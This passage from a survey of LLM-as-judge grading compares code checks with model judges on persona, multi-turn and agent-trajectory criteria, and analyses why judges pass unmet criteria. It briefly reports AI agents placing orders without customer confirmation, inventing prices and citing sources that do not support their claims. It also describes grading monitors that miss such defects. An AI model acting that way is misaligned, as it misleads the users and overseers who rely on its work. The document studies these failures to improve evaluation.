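A program can also give the correct verdict without showing why the model failed. One of Vasileva's requirements bans a letter from the whole answer. The models broke it 5,267 times, but in 989 of those cases the model had declined the task as impossible and used the letter while explaining why. For GPT-5.2, 443 of its 493 failures were refusals of this kind. "Not met" is the correct verdict for them, but a reader who sees only the verdicts could mistake them for careless spelling. Another 46 failures across all the models came from how the program treated capital letters.

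Evaluators must also decide how to score near misses. Under a strict rule, a 48-word answer fails a requirement for exactly 50 words, although Vasileva also records a partial score of about 0.96 for it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) describes a benchmark whose programs return only a degree of compliance, from 0 to 1. Both approaches are reasonable, but their scores are not interchangeable.

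Writing a separate program for every criterion takes time, so some projects have a language model write them. The model can misread a criterion and build that misreading into the code. *CCTU* (2026), which presents a tool-use benchmark, describes a generated program that was supposed to check whether an answer used Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and emphasis, but accepted only answers that contained all three. Another program, written to check for JSON, also checked the answer's length, which was a separate requirement. Human annotators corrected both. Judges add requirements in the same way, but a faulty program applies them to every answer. Errors in a program are also easier to find, because anyone can read the code.

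### Dividing the work between code and judge

Most hybrid systems use programs to check the criteria that have an exact test and leave the rest to a judge. The ComplexBench benchmark, from *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024), also uses a language model to extract the relevant text before the program runs. If a criterion limits the length of a summary, the model copies the summary out of the answer, and a hand-written rule then measures only that passage.

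In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), some of whom later worked on RuVerBench, used programs to check length, format and keywords during training, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check style and content. A language model wrote the programs, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read them, probably because the requirements they checked were so simple.

Su and colleagues automated the division itself. Their system, NSVIF, uses a language model to split an instruction into separate requirements and decide which ones a program can check. It then writes programs to check those, judges the remaining requirements and combines the results with a logic solver.

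All three projects compared code with a judge on the same material.

| Source and date | Task | Judge without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2024 | Verdicts on single criteria that a rule can check | 82.0% (GPT-4, November 2023 version) | 95.4% |
| *VerIF*, June 2025 | Choosing between two answers, one of which breaks a length, format or keyword requirement | 31.5% (QwQ-32B) | 60.6% (code alone) |
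| Su and colleagues, January 2026 | Verdicts on whole answers with two to ten requirements | 84.1% (GPT-4.1) | 95.0% |

Code did better in every row, but the rows measure different things. Choosing between two answers at random would be right half the time, so QwQ-32B probably got its low scores in *VerIF* because it often gave both answers the same verdict and failed to separate them. The scores do not mean that it was wrong on 68.5% of individual criteria.

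Su and colleagues give the clearest evidence of what code contributes, because they tested their system both with and without its programs, keeping everything else the same. On 820 answers, the system made 81 wrong passes and 49 wrong fails when GPT-4.1 judged every requirement, and 23 wrong passes and 18 wrong fails when programs checked the exact requirements. An ordinary GPT-4.1 judge that gave one verdict on the whole answer made 347 wrong passes and 2 wrong fails. Many of the answers it accepted had the right topic and tone but missed something exact, such as a word count.

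How much a developer gains by checking criteria with a program depends on how many of them suit it. Eight of the ten kinds of requirement in Su and colleagues' test suit checking by a program, a far larger share than in most rubrics. In ComplexBench, rules could settle only 17% of the criteria, so the 13-point improvement on those raised overall agreement with people from 85.6% to just 87.8%.

The training results for *VerIF* support the same conclusion. A model trained with both code checks and a judge scored 84.5% on IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that code can check. The score fell to 81.7% when the judge checked every requirement during training, and to 74.7% when training used only the code checks and ignored the other requirements. About 78% of the requirements in the training data concerned style or content, so dropping the judge removed most of the feedback.

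Some criteria have one part that a program can check and another that needs a judge. *LIFT* (2026), a system for grading long documents section by section, uses programs to check exact requirements but sends criteria about tables, lists and code snippets to a judge, Gemma-4-31B. A program can detect a table, but one of these criteria requires a comparison, and a judge has to read the table to tell whether it makes one.

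### Errors where code and judge meet

A hybrid system can fail when the model sends work to the program. In all 23 of NSVIF's wrong passes with GPT-4.1, the model altered the answer while sending it to the program, which then correctly approved a text the chatbot had never written. Of the 18 wrong fails, 12 came from the model's judgement of tone or topic, and 4 occurred after the system failed to produce a working program and fell back on the judge.

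NSVIF can also misclassify which criteria to check with code. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, misclassified at least one requirement in 508 of the 820 instructions. It treated topics as checkable by code, and for an answer about education it wrote code that searched for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF had an F1 score of 37.3%, compared with 66.6% when GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary judge of the whole answer. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were good with the share of good answers that were accepted. A developer with a fixed rubric can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which criteria to check with code.

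For the captain's list, a model could copy the titles and years from the answer and a program could compare the years. The program should first confirm that each title and year appears in the answer, which would catch altered text. It should also confirm that the model copied all four books. If the model left out *Captains Courageous*, the remaining years (1883, 1900 and 1952) would be in order, and the program would pass a list that is out of order.

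## Criteria about persona and tone

Persona criteria, such as whether the answer sounds like a retired ship's captain, need a reader to judge them, whereas a program can compare the years in the captain's list. A single persona verdict often combines several decisions.

### Four decisions in one criterion

One RubricEval criterion requires the chatbot to talk like a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. Suppose a user asks her what she wants to be when she grows up, and the chatbot replies, "Um... maybe a vet? I like animals. Sorry, that's a boring answer. Veterinary schools have competitive admissions, so I'm prioritising my science grades." The last sentence breaks the persona because it sounds like a careers adviser.

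| Decision | In the vet reply | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | The girl speaks every sentence | Reading the last sentence as a narrator's comment |
| What she would know and say | Liking animals fits, but knowing about admissions doesn't | Passing the last sentence because it is true |
| Whether the style fits | The hesitation and the apology fit, but "prioritising" doesn't | Stopping at "um" |
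| Whether a lapse is serious enough to fail | One sentence in four is out of character | Failing every slip, or excusing all of them |

The criterion does not define how serious a lapse must be to count as a failure, so two careful readers could agree about every sentence and still reach opposite verdicts.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) scored some of these decisions separately. Their judge, Atla Selene Mini, gave each reply separate marks from 1 to 5 for fitting the character's background, matching the character's personality and style, and avoiding out-of-character remarks, such as mentioning that it is a language model. On the last scale, a 4 allows minor slips that leave the character mostly intact, and a 3 means clear lapses that make it less believable. The vet reply would lose marks for background and style but none for out-of-character remarks.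 One of the researchers independently marked 50 replies and gave the same mark as the judge 64% of the time and a mark within one point 94% of the time, so most of their disagreements were by a single point.

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides persona differently, into the reply's purpose, how the speaker treats the other person, and wording. For each part, the judge chooses between a description that fits the character, an unclear one and one that doesn't fit. The score is the average probability that the judge gives to the fitting descriptions. On the hardest of three test sets, Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, scored the in-character reply higher in 80.9% of pairs with this method and 71.7% with a single mark out of 5 (ties count as half). GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with a single mark, and people reached 90.5% on a smaller sample. Some of Qwen2.5's gain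 may come from the finer scores, since marks out of 5 often produce ties.

### Whether persona is harder than other criteria

Pan and colleagues describe persona, like format, as difficult for every judge they tested. Their accuracies from March 2026, in percent, mostly support this.

| Criterion type | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and persona | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
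| Style and tone | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| All 13 types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

Three of the judges were between 3.8 and 6.4 points less accurate on persona than overall, and Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b were less accurate on persona than on any of the other 12 types. GPT-4o was 0.8 points more accurate on persona than overall, a difference that could easily be chance, and it was less accurate on order, format and several other types than on persona. Persona looks like a weakness of GPT-4o in Pan and colleagues' comparison because they used the average for the "style" group, which the model's high accuracy on tone raised to 74.7%.

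Tone was easier to grade than persona for all four judges. A criterion such as "a friendly tone throughout" names one quality, and most readers know what friendliness sounds like. To grade a response written as a painfully shy 11-year-old girl, the judge has to work out what she would say.

The persona scores may also understate the judges' ability. Pan and colleagues suggest that correctness is not always clearly defined for persona and that some cases are borderline. This would make the reference labels less reliable too, so more of them may be wrong for persona than for other types.

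### PersonaEval: who is speaking

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *PersonaEval* whether models can identify who is speaking. They argue that a judge that attributes a line to the wrong character cannot reliably assess how well the character was played.

Their test has 28,565 short dialogues, all written or spoken by people. Of these, 26,208 come from English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays and 699 from videos in which an expert explains a subject to people at five levels, from child to fellow expert. The model receives the first speaker's name and line, a reply from an unnamed character, and profiles of four candidates, or five for the videos. It then estimates how likely each candidate is to have given the reply. An answer is correct if the model assigns the right candidate the highest probability. In the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates have profiles similar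 to the right one's. Zhou and colleagues also removed very short replies and every case in which the model Qwen-max assigned the right candidate a probability above 50%.

In August 2025 the best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 version), which identified 68.8% of speakers. DeepSeek-R1 identified 64.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0% and GPT-4o 40.9%. Twenty students averaged 90.8%.

But the students and the models answered different questions. The students had 50 dialogues on which DeepSeek-R1 had been confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues consider this a conservative choice, because a strong model had found these dialogues hard. It may also have helped the students. DeepSeek-R1 would probably have spread its probabilities across several characters on a truly ambiguous line, so the students probably saw few such lines, while the models had to answer them too. The true gap could therefore be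 smaller or larger than 22 points, but the students clearly found many of DeepSeek-R1's confident mistakes easy to avoid.

In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and an unnamed speaker, who is in fact Ron, calls him "Harry" and says he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, gave a 75% probability that the speaker was Hermione and 10% that it was Ron, explaining that the measured tone didn't suit Ron. If that explanation is accurate, the model gave more weight to a general impression of style than to direct evidence in the dialogue. A judge that does the same might fail a response because a hot-tempered character stays calm, even when the scene calls for calm.

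PersonaEval tests whether a judge can identify which character is speaking, not how accurately it grades persona criteria. In most rubric grading, the judge already knows which character the chatbot is supposed to play and only has to decide whether a reply suits that character, which can be easier than choosing among similar ones. A line of Ron's may suit Hermione equally well, so a judge that mistakenly attributes it to Hermione could still be right to pass it as a good line for Ron. The test is more relevant to scenes with several characters, where a judge may blame one for another's words. Its answer key also has at least one apparent error. Tywin Lannister is listed as the speaker of a line from *A Storm of Swords*, but according to the accompanying analysis, only his son Tyrion fits.

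The videos more closely resemble the problem of the shy girl, because the model has to recognise how people of different ages and levels of knowledge talk. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 58.2% to 40.9% on the whole test but lost by 34.7% to 56.7% on the videos. A developer who needs a judge for child characters should therefore test it on such characters.

The newest models in these results date from mid-2025. Training in reasoning seems to help. QwQ-32B, which has that training, scored 54.0%, while Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without it, scored 37.7%. Judges from late 2026 may well do better, but we can't tell from the 2025 scores by how much.

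### PersEvalBench: too little or too much personal information

"Persona" can also mean what an assistant knows about its user. In October 2026 Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, tested whether judges can tell when an assistant uses such information properly. They built 403 scenarios, each with a long conversation, a final request and two answers. One answer uses the user's history appropriately. The other makes one of nine kinds of error, which fall into three families:

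- **Too little.** A mother has said repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy, and the assistant recommends a gym's nutrition station without mentioning it.
- **Too much.** A user who rents out a holiday home has a strict cancellation policy, and the assistant brings it up when the user asks about booking a restaurant.
- **Misapplied.** A user first insists on online courses and later accepts a mix of online and in-person teaching, but the assistant still recommends only online ones.

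The judge reads the conversation and one answer, then returns "right", "under" (too little) or "over" (too much). For misapplied information, either "under" or "over" counts as correct, because the answer neglects one fact and relies too heavily on another. Two people did the same task on 100 of the scenarios. For those 100 scenarios, the table gives the percentage of errors recognised and the false-alarm rate, which is the percentage of appropriate answers judged "under" or "over" and would be the rate of wrong fails in rubric grading.

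| Judge | Too little | Too much | Misapplied | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 1.0 |
| People (average of two) | 94.4 | 56.3 | 81.3 | 5.5 |

On all 403 scenarios, the false-alarm rates were 24.6% for Kimi K2.5, 12.2% for GLM-5, 10.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5% for Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but withheld its individual scores, so Kimi K2.5 is the best judge only among those with published results.

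The largest gap between people and judges is on answers that use too little. Each person recognised 34 of the 36 errors, and Kimi K2.5 recognised 23. On answers that use too much, people did worse than Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. A tendency to find fault could explain Kimi K2.5's result, given its false alarms, but GLM-5 raised only slightly more false alarms than people did. The two people may have been more tolerant of an assistant that mentions something irrelevant.

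Part of the gap on "too little" comes from the scoring, which marks a judge wrong if it fails an answer for the opposite fault. Across all five judges, 26.6% of verdicts on the "too little" answers were "over". Those verdicts would be correct fails if the criterion only required appropriate use of personal information. But the direction matters to a developer who uses the verdicts to decide what to change. If an assistant had overlooked a peanut allergy, making it use less of the user's history would make it worse.

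Judges had most trouble when the assistant gave a real preference too much weight. In one example, the user needs a dermatologist urgently, can manage only private one-to-one appointments, and would prefer a woman "if possible", but the assistant makes the preference for a woman its main concern. Judges recognised between 10.6% (Qwen3-32B) and 42.6% (Kimi K2.5) of such errors. Every fact in the answer is correct, so the judge has to decide how much each one should count. Marking the relevant messages in the conversation raised the four judges' overall recognition by only 1.5 to 4 points, which suggests that finding the information was not the main difficulty.

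### Judge error or reasonable disagreement

Persona has no single right answer, so one could argue that a judge cannot be wrong about it. Judges sometimes disagree widely on open-ended tasks. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) describes two tasks as having no single correct answer, and on one of them DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of only 0.47.

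Many different replies can suit a character, but some plainly don't, and people often agree about which. In *From Facts to Insights* (May 2026), a study of role-playing agents, two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.88, and GPT-5.1's scores had correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 with theirs. The model therefore ranked replies almost as the annotators did. It might still fail replies that they would pass, because correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness.

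Under some reference labels, a judge's reasonable verdict counts as an error. In an example from Li and colleagues' hardest test set, an agreeable character has just finished a book with a friend's help. One reply thanks the friend for being selfless and kind. Another thanks the friend and proposes dinner and drinks to celebrate. The second is labeled out of character because the source dataset gives it as an extravert's reply. But it is also warm and grateful, and agreeable people can be outgoing, so a judge could reasonably pass it on a criterion requiring warmth. Chance-corrected agreement among the three human annotators was 0.57 on this set and 0.69 on the easiest one.

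Independent labels from several people help separate judge errors from reasonable disagreements. Suppose three people label 50 persona criteria. They agree unanimously on 40 and split on 10. A judge matches them on 36 of the 40 and matches the majority on 5 of the 10. Its accuracy is 82% overall but 90% where people agree. The four mismatches on unanimous labels are probably judge errors. The other five may be reasonable disagreements, and a developer should report them separately.

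Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on the cases in their human-labelled sample where a judge had contradicted the reference label. Two people independently reviewed these cases. Both supported the label in 72.8% of them, both rejected it in 7.8%, and they disagreed with each other in the remaining fifth or so. Most of the mismatches were therefore judge errors, but counting them all as errors would overstate how often the judges were wrong.

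More specific criteria can reduce disagreements. Luz de Araujo and colleagues defined a refusal as an explicit statement that the character will not or cannot answer, and told the judge, Atla Selene Mini, to ignore sarcasm, mockery and answers given in a character's voice. The judge and the human marker agreed on 98% of 50 replies (kappa 0.96), but on only 72% (kappa 0.44) when choosing the better of two answers to a question about a character's life or expertise. Refusals are easier to recognise than good acting, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

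For the shy girl, a rubric could require that she mention only things an 11-year-old would know, that she volunteer little about herself, and that no more than one sentence sound like an adult's. The vet reply would fail the knowledge requirement but meet the limit on adult-sounding sentences, and a reader could see why it lost points. But a criterion can be too narrow. A limit of three short sentences would fail a long, nervous apology, although that may be an excellent portrayal of shyness. Before adopting new wording, the rubric's author could ask people to label the same replies under both versions and look for replies that they pass as a whole but fail on individual requirements.

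## Criteria that depend on earlier turns or long agent records

A judge mostly needs just the reply to decide whether it sounds like a shy 11-year-old. The retired captain's rubric also requires the answer to leave out the book the user has already read, and the judge can identify that book only from the earlier conversation.

### Following a reference back

Suppose the captain's user mentions *Moby-Dick* in the first message and later writes, "Sorry, I was thinking of *Billy Budd*. I never got round to the whale one." To check the criterion, a judge has to:

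1. find the messages about books the user has read;
2. work out what each expression refers to, here that "the whale one" is *Moby-Dick*;
3. apply the later change, so that *Billy Budd* counts as read and *Moby-Dick* does not;
4. check the final list against the corrected information.

A judge that reads only the first message will wrongly fail a list containing *Moby-Dick* and wrongly pass one containing *Billy Budd*, so the same oversight can cause errors in both directions. The mistake isn't visible in the final list, because both books are well-known sea stories.

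Questions in MT-Bench have a second turn that builds on the first, such as a request to rewrite the previous response with every sentence starting with "A". When Zheng and colleagues put the two turns into separate prompts in 2023, the judge struggled to locate the assistant's earlier reply. In one case, a mistaken reference led GPT-4 to an inaccurate verdict. Showing the judge the complete conversation in one prompt and asking it to focus on the second question greatly reduced the problem.

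A judge can also understand what a follow-up question refers to and still misjudge the accuracy of an answer. In one example, a user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks, "How does it affect my daily life?" GPT-4 correctly took "it" to mean the bond purchases, but then praised the better answer as accurate, although that answer says the purchases may raise interest rates, when they normally lower them.

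As of March 2026, most of the judges whose results Pan and colleagues broke down by criterion type had higher plain accuracy on multi-turn coherence than overall. Multi-turn coherence is their type for criteria that depend on earlier turns.

| Criterion type | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn coherence | 91.0 | 89.0 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| All 13 types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

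Qwen3-235B was more accurate on this type than on any other. This type was o3-mini's second worst, even though the model did very well on order. Comparing neighbouring items in a list and tracing a reference through a conversation seem to be separate skills.

Pan and colleagues suggest that conversation history can help a judge by providing extra cues. Their evidence covers every criterion attached to a multi-turn conversation, including those about format or tone. On RubricEval's hard subset, 10 of 12 judges had a higher balanced accuracy on multi-turn conversations than their average across all four kinds of instruction. On the easy subset, only 6 of 10 did, and the four exceptions were open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. History may mainly help judges that are strong enough to use it. But the conversations came with different criteria from the other instructions, so the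 history may not be the cause. A direct test would have the same judge grade the same criteria with and without the earlier turns.

### An ordering agent and its release check

Results were much worse for a commercial chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the chatbot's automatic checks with a human review of the transcripts. The chatbot searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions in English or Mandarin, and is supposed to place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. A program generated the test conversations, most of which had five to nine user turns.

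In one example, the user asks for the total for a flat white, then how much caffeine it contains and whether it is stronger than a latte. The user's last message is "ok cool, just confirm my order", which refers to a proposal three turns back. If the chatbot has lost that proposal or silently changed the price, its final message may still look fine.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model, which they do not name, to judge each conversation. It returned a pass or fail on each of three criteria (intent, brand voice and personalisation) and could add a note about a suspected bug. A ledger recorded the failed criteria. A separate release check determined whether the conversation as a whole passed.

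In a batch of 31 conversations, the human review found nine recurring problems, and the automatic system had captured two of them (22%). In a batch of 100, the review confirmed 23 defects and the release check flagged none. Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to the release check and present them as the judge's recall, the share of real problems it catches. By the numbering of their rounds, however, the larger batch includes all 31 conversations from the smaller one. The release check passed every one of them, so it cannot have captured the two problems. Those two probably came from the ledger, in which case the results measure different parts of the system.

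Zhang and colleagues also rated how well the system catches several kinds of defect and sorted them by the context needed.

| Defect | Context needed | Rating of how well the system catches it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic | One turn | Medium |
| A reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| An invented price or total | One turn, plus the cart data | Low |
| An item in the cart that the customer never added | Several turns | Low |
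| An order placed without confirmation, or not placed despite it | Several turns | Very low |
| Escalation that stays switched on after the customer writes "nevermind" | The whole conversation | Almost none |
| A lost link between "my order" and the last proposal | The whole conversation | Almost none |

Misses become more common as the context gets longer, but the ratings are given in words, not counts, so the size of the trend is unknown. The invented price is partly an exception. It appears in a single reply, yet the system rarely catches it because the judge doesn't compare the price with the cart data.

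The judge's notes suggest that many of the misses happened for a different reason, which is that the rubric had no category for the problem. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125. According to a keyword search, 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. The rubric had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, the loosest of its three criteria. Across the whole project, the review confirmed 30 recurring problems, and 15 of them were in areas without a category of their own, such as keeping track of the order or handling allergies.

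The release check never used the judge's scores or notes, so better filing would not have stopped a release. The check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. All 220 conversations passed. In an earlier set of 381, the check failed 121 conversations, all because the chatbot had not responded.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects defects but the system discards its notes. They show that the notes are discarded, but they did not compare the 125 notes with human labels, so they have not shown that the notes are correct. Two annotators independently read 80 of the project's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a combined total of 16 different conversations, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets had similar defect rates, about two-thirds of the notes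 would be false alarms even if the judge had caught every real defect. Connecting the notes directly to the release check could then block many sound conversations.

The paper is also unclear about how much of the conversation the judge used. In one place it describes the judge as scoring the transcript, and in another as scoring only the last turn. A judge limited to the last turn could not detect a lost proposal, whatever categories it had.

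The results come from one product, and all three authors work at Lumivate, the company behind it. The samples are small. With nine problems, the true capture rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%, and 0 out of 23 is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The test program also favoured situations like cancelled orders and complicated diets, which produce many defects that span several turns. With ordinary customers, a larger share of the defects would probably be simple ones, which the system catches more often.

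### Naming the flaw in a conversation

A rubric with more categories might have helped the ordering agent's judge classify what it observed. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 judges a full set of categories and tested whether they could use them. In May 2026 the judges read pairs of conversations about machine-learning papers, biomedical research or company filings. One conversation in each pair had a single flaw in one turn. A judge's response counted as correct only if it named the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

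Two of the seven types can only be recognised by comparing turns: the assistant contradicts something it said earlier, or it breaks an instruction the user gave earlier. For the other five, the flawed turn and the source documents are usually enough:

- it avoids the central question;
- it buries the answer in a muddled structure;
- it invents an answer that the documents do not contain;
- it guesses at the meaning of an ambiguous question when it should ask;
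- it refuses a question that the documents answer.

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and checked them, and 652 of 1,200 pairs passed all the filters. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the two conversations in each pair separately, because otherwise a judge could find the flaw by looking for the one passage that differed.

They rated judges and pairs together on an Elo scale, the system used in chess. A judge has a 50% chance on a pair with the same rating as its own, and the chance changes with the difference:

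chance of a correct response = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) ÷ 400))

The hardest type was guessing at an ambiguous question, with a median rating of 1525. Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest, both at 849. The ratings correspond to roughly these chances of a fully correct response on a typical pair.

| Judge (May 2026) | Rating | Ambiguous question | Invented answer or refusal |
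|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 867 | 2% | 53% |

Contradictions and forgotten instructions fell between these extremes. Ambiguous questions were harder to recognise, as were badly organised answers whose facts were all correct. Flaws that depend on an earlier turn are therefore not the hardest to find, although the ratings from the ordering agent might suggest they are. Some of the difficulty with ambiguous questions may come from doubtful labels, though. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and removed 17 as mislabelled or open to more than one classification, and 11 of those 17 involved ambiguous questions.

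Weaker judges in RankJudge tended to label all kinds of flaws as evasions of the question, and the weakest overused that label by 41.6 percentage points. The ordering agent's judge similarly put cart problems under brand voice, but RankJudge's judges had the right categories available. Adding categories to a rubric may help a strong judge, but a weak one may still put most problems under the vaguest label.

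gpt-oss-120b ranks 20th out of 21 in RankJudge, which is surprising given its 89.0% on multi-turn coherence in RubricEval. The most important difference between the tasks is probably that in RubricEval the criterion specifies what the judge should check, while in RankJudge the judge has to find the problem in one of two conversations and then classify it.

GPT-5.5's second place may be less reliable, because it was judging conversations it had written. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first.

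### Checking an agent's whole trajectory

An agent's trajectory can be far longer than a conversation, and even a precise criterion may require evidence from many parts of it. To verify "The agent ran the tests", a judge needs to find only one matching tool call and its result, but to verify "The agent read every file before editing it", it has to check each edit and what came before it. A judge that misreads one edit in 100 as a violation would wrongly fail about a third of trajectories in which the agent made 40 edits and followed this rule every time.

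The average research report in RuVerBench is 7,100 tokens long, and the average coding trajectory is 49,400. The table gives balanced accuracies, in percent, that Peng and colleagues published in June 2026. The last four columns are the coding categories. "Tools" covers tool calls and the use of their results, "rules" covers safety, system and project rules, "task" covers what the user asked for, and "planning" covers progress and to-do lists.

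| Judge | Research reports | Coding | Tools | Rules | Task | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 84.9 | 74.4 |
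| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 70.2 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| Median of all 18 judges | 90.0 | 79.3 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 81.5 | 81.1 |

Peng and colleagues identify tools and rules as the main weak spots in coding, and the medians support this. The judge has to know what each tool accepts, read what the tool returned, and remember rules that may appear only once, near the start. But it is mostly the lower-ranked judges that are weak in these categories. Tools was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's best category, rules was Claude Opus 4.7's best, and task was GPT-5.4's worst.

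Small differences between the coding categories may also be due to chance. The trajectories fail only 145 criteria in total, about 36 per category on average, and half of each balanced accuracy score depends on those cases. That alone gives a typical score a margin of error of about 6 points. The 15.7-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on planning and tools is harder to attribute to chance.

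For research reports, the median judge scored higher on form than on substance, with about 94% on format, 91% on numbers, 89% on facts and 87% on logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was again an exception, scoring highest on logic, at 95.7%.

Of the 18 judges, 17 did worse on coding trajectories than on research reports. The drop was 2.0 points for GPT-5.4, 8.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 15.8 for Qwen3.5-27B, so two judges that score equally well on reports can score very differently on trajectories. Length could explain the drop, as could the failed attempts, repairs and technical detail that the trajectories contain and the reports lack. Measured against the final labels, human annotators also did worse on coding, averaging 90.5% compared with 94.5% on reports. A researcher could separate the effects of length and difficulty by adding irrelevant steps to a short trajectory and asking the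 same question about it.

### Failures planted in research agents' work

A research report can be fluent and well formatted even if the agent searched badly or misread its sources. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges detect such failures. They had a language model edit one step or passage in research agents' records and reports to introduce a specific failure, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that each edit introduced the intended failure and no other major one, with a kappa of 0.86. The judge then scored the original and the altered version separately, and was counted as detecting the failure if it gave the original a higher score.

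| Where the failure was | Examples | Cases | Best judge (May 2026) | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Repeating the same search, ignoring evidence already found | 140 | gpt-oss-120b | 45.7% |
| Tool use | Leaving a condition out of a search, citing a source that does not support the claim | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | Missing part of the question, contradicting itself | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

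Equal scores count as a miss, so a judge that gives every record the same mark scores zero, and these figures are not comparable with the 50% that guessing would achieve in a forced choice. Qwen3-32B detected none of the 140 reasoning failures, most likely because it scored both versions alike. Even so, the threshold for detection was low. For a full record, judges gave marks from 1 to 5 for four general qualities, including coherence and agreement with the evidence, and they only had to lower one mark by one point to detect a failure.

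GPT-5.4 detected 10 of the 11 cases in which an agent had chosen the wrong kind of tool. Judges did far worse at detecting unsupported claims, which they could identify only by comparing them with what a tool had returned. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, detecting 51.9% of the cases in which the agent credited a claim to a source that did not support it or stated a fact that appeared in none of its sources.

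Wang and colleagues also had judges score only the altered step, showing them that step and the ones before it. On reasoning failures, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. A single bad step probably has little effect on a judge's impression of a long record, but it is easier to notice when the judge is grading only that step.

The judge in this setup also knows where to look. In ordinary use, nobody knows which step is faulty, so the judge would have to grade all of them and might mark down sound ones. The experiment does not measure how often that happens. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also better at noticing shallow reflection and drift away from the question when they read the whole record or report than when they graded step by step, since each part can look reasonable in isolation.

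## Why judges pass unmet criteria and fail met ones

A judge can return the wrong verdict even when all the evidence it needs is on a single page. The same few mechanisms cause these errors across criteria about order, persona, facts and agents' behaviour, because they affect how the judge compares the evidence with the wording of the criterion.

### How unmet criteria pass

The largest classification of wrong passes comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who built it in May 2026 by clustering GPT-5.4's diagnoses of 53,447 cases. The cases come from four training runs in which either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b, both OpenAI models, graded answers to medical or science questions. Each case is a criterion that the judge had newly accepted within the previous 25 training steps, although the whole reference panel rejected it. The classification has three families with two types each.

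The table gives each type's share, with invented examples about anaemia in pregnancy. (The shares of the two smallest types come from subtraction.)

| Family | Type | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion (36.0%) | One part missing | 32.9% | States that plasma increases more than red cells and that this dilutes the blood | "Your plasma increases more than your red cells." |
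| | Too few items | 3.1% | Lists at least three symptoms | "You may feel tired and short of breath." |
| Unstated content treated as stated (34.6%) | Claim inferred from context | 17.9% | States that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy | "Your midwife will check your blood at several appointments." |
| | Reason, contrast or qualifier missing | 16.6% | Advises against tea with iron tablets because it reduces absorption | "Don't drink tea with your iron tablets." |
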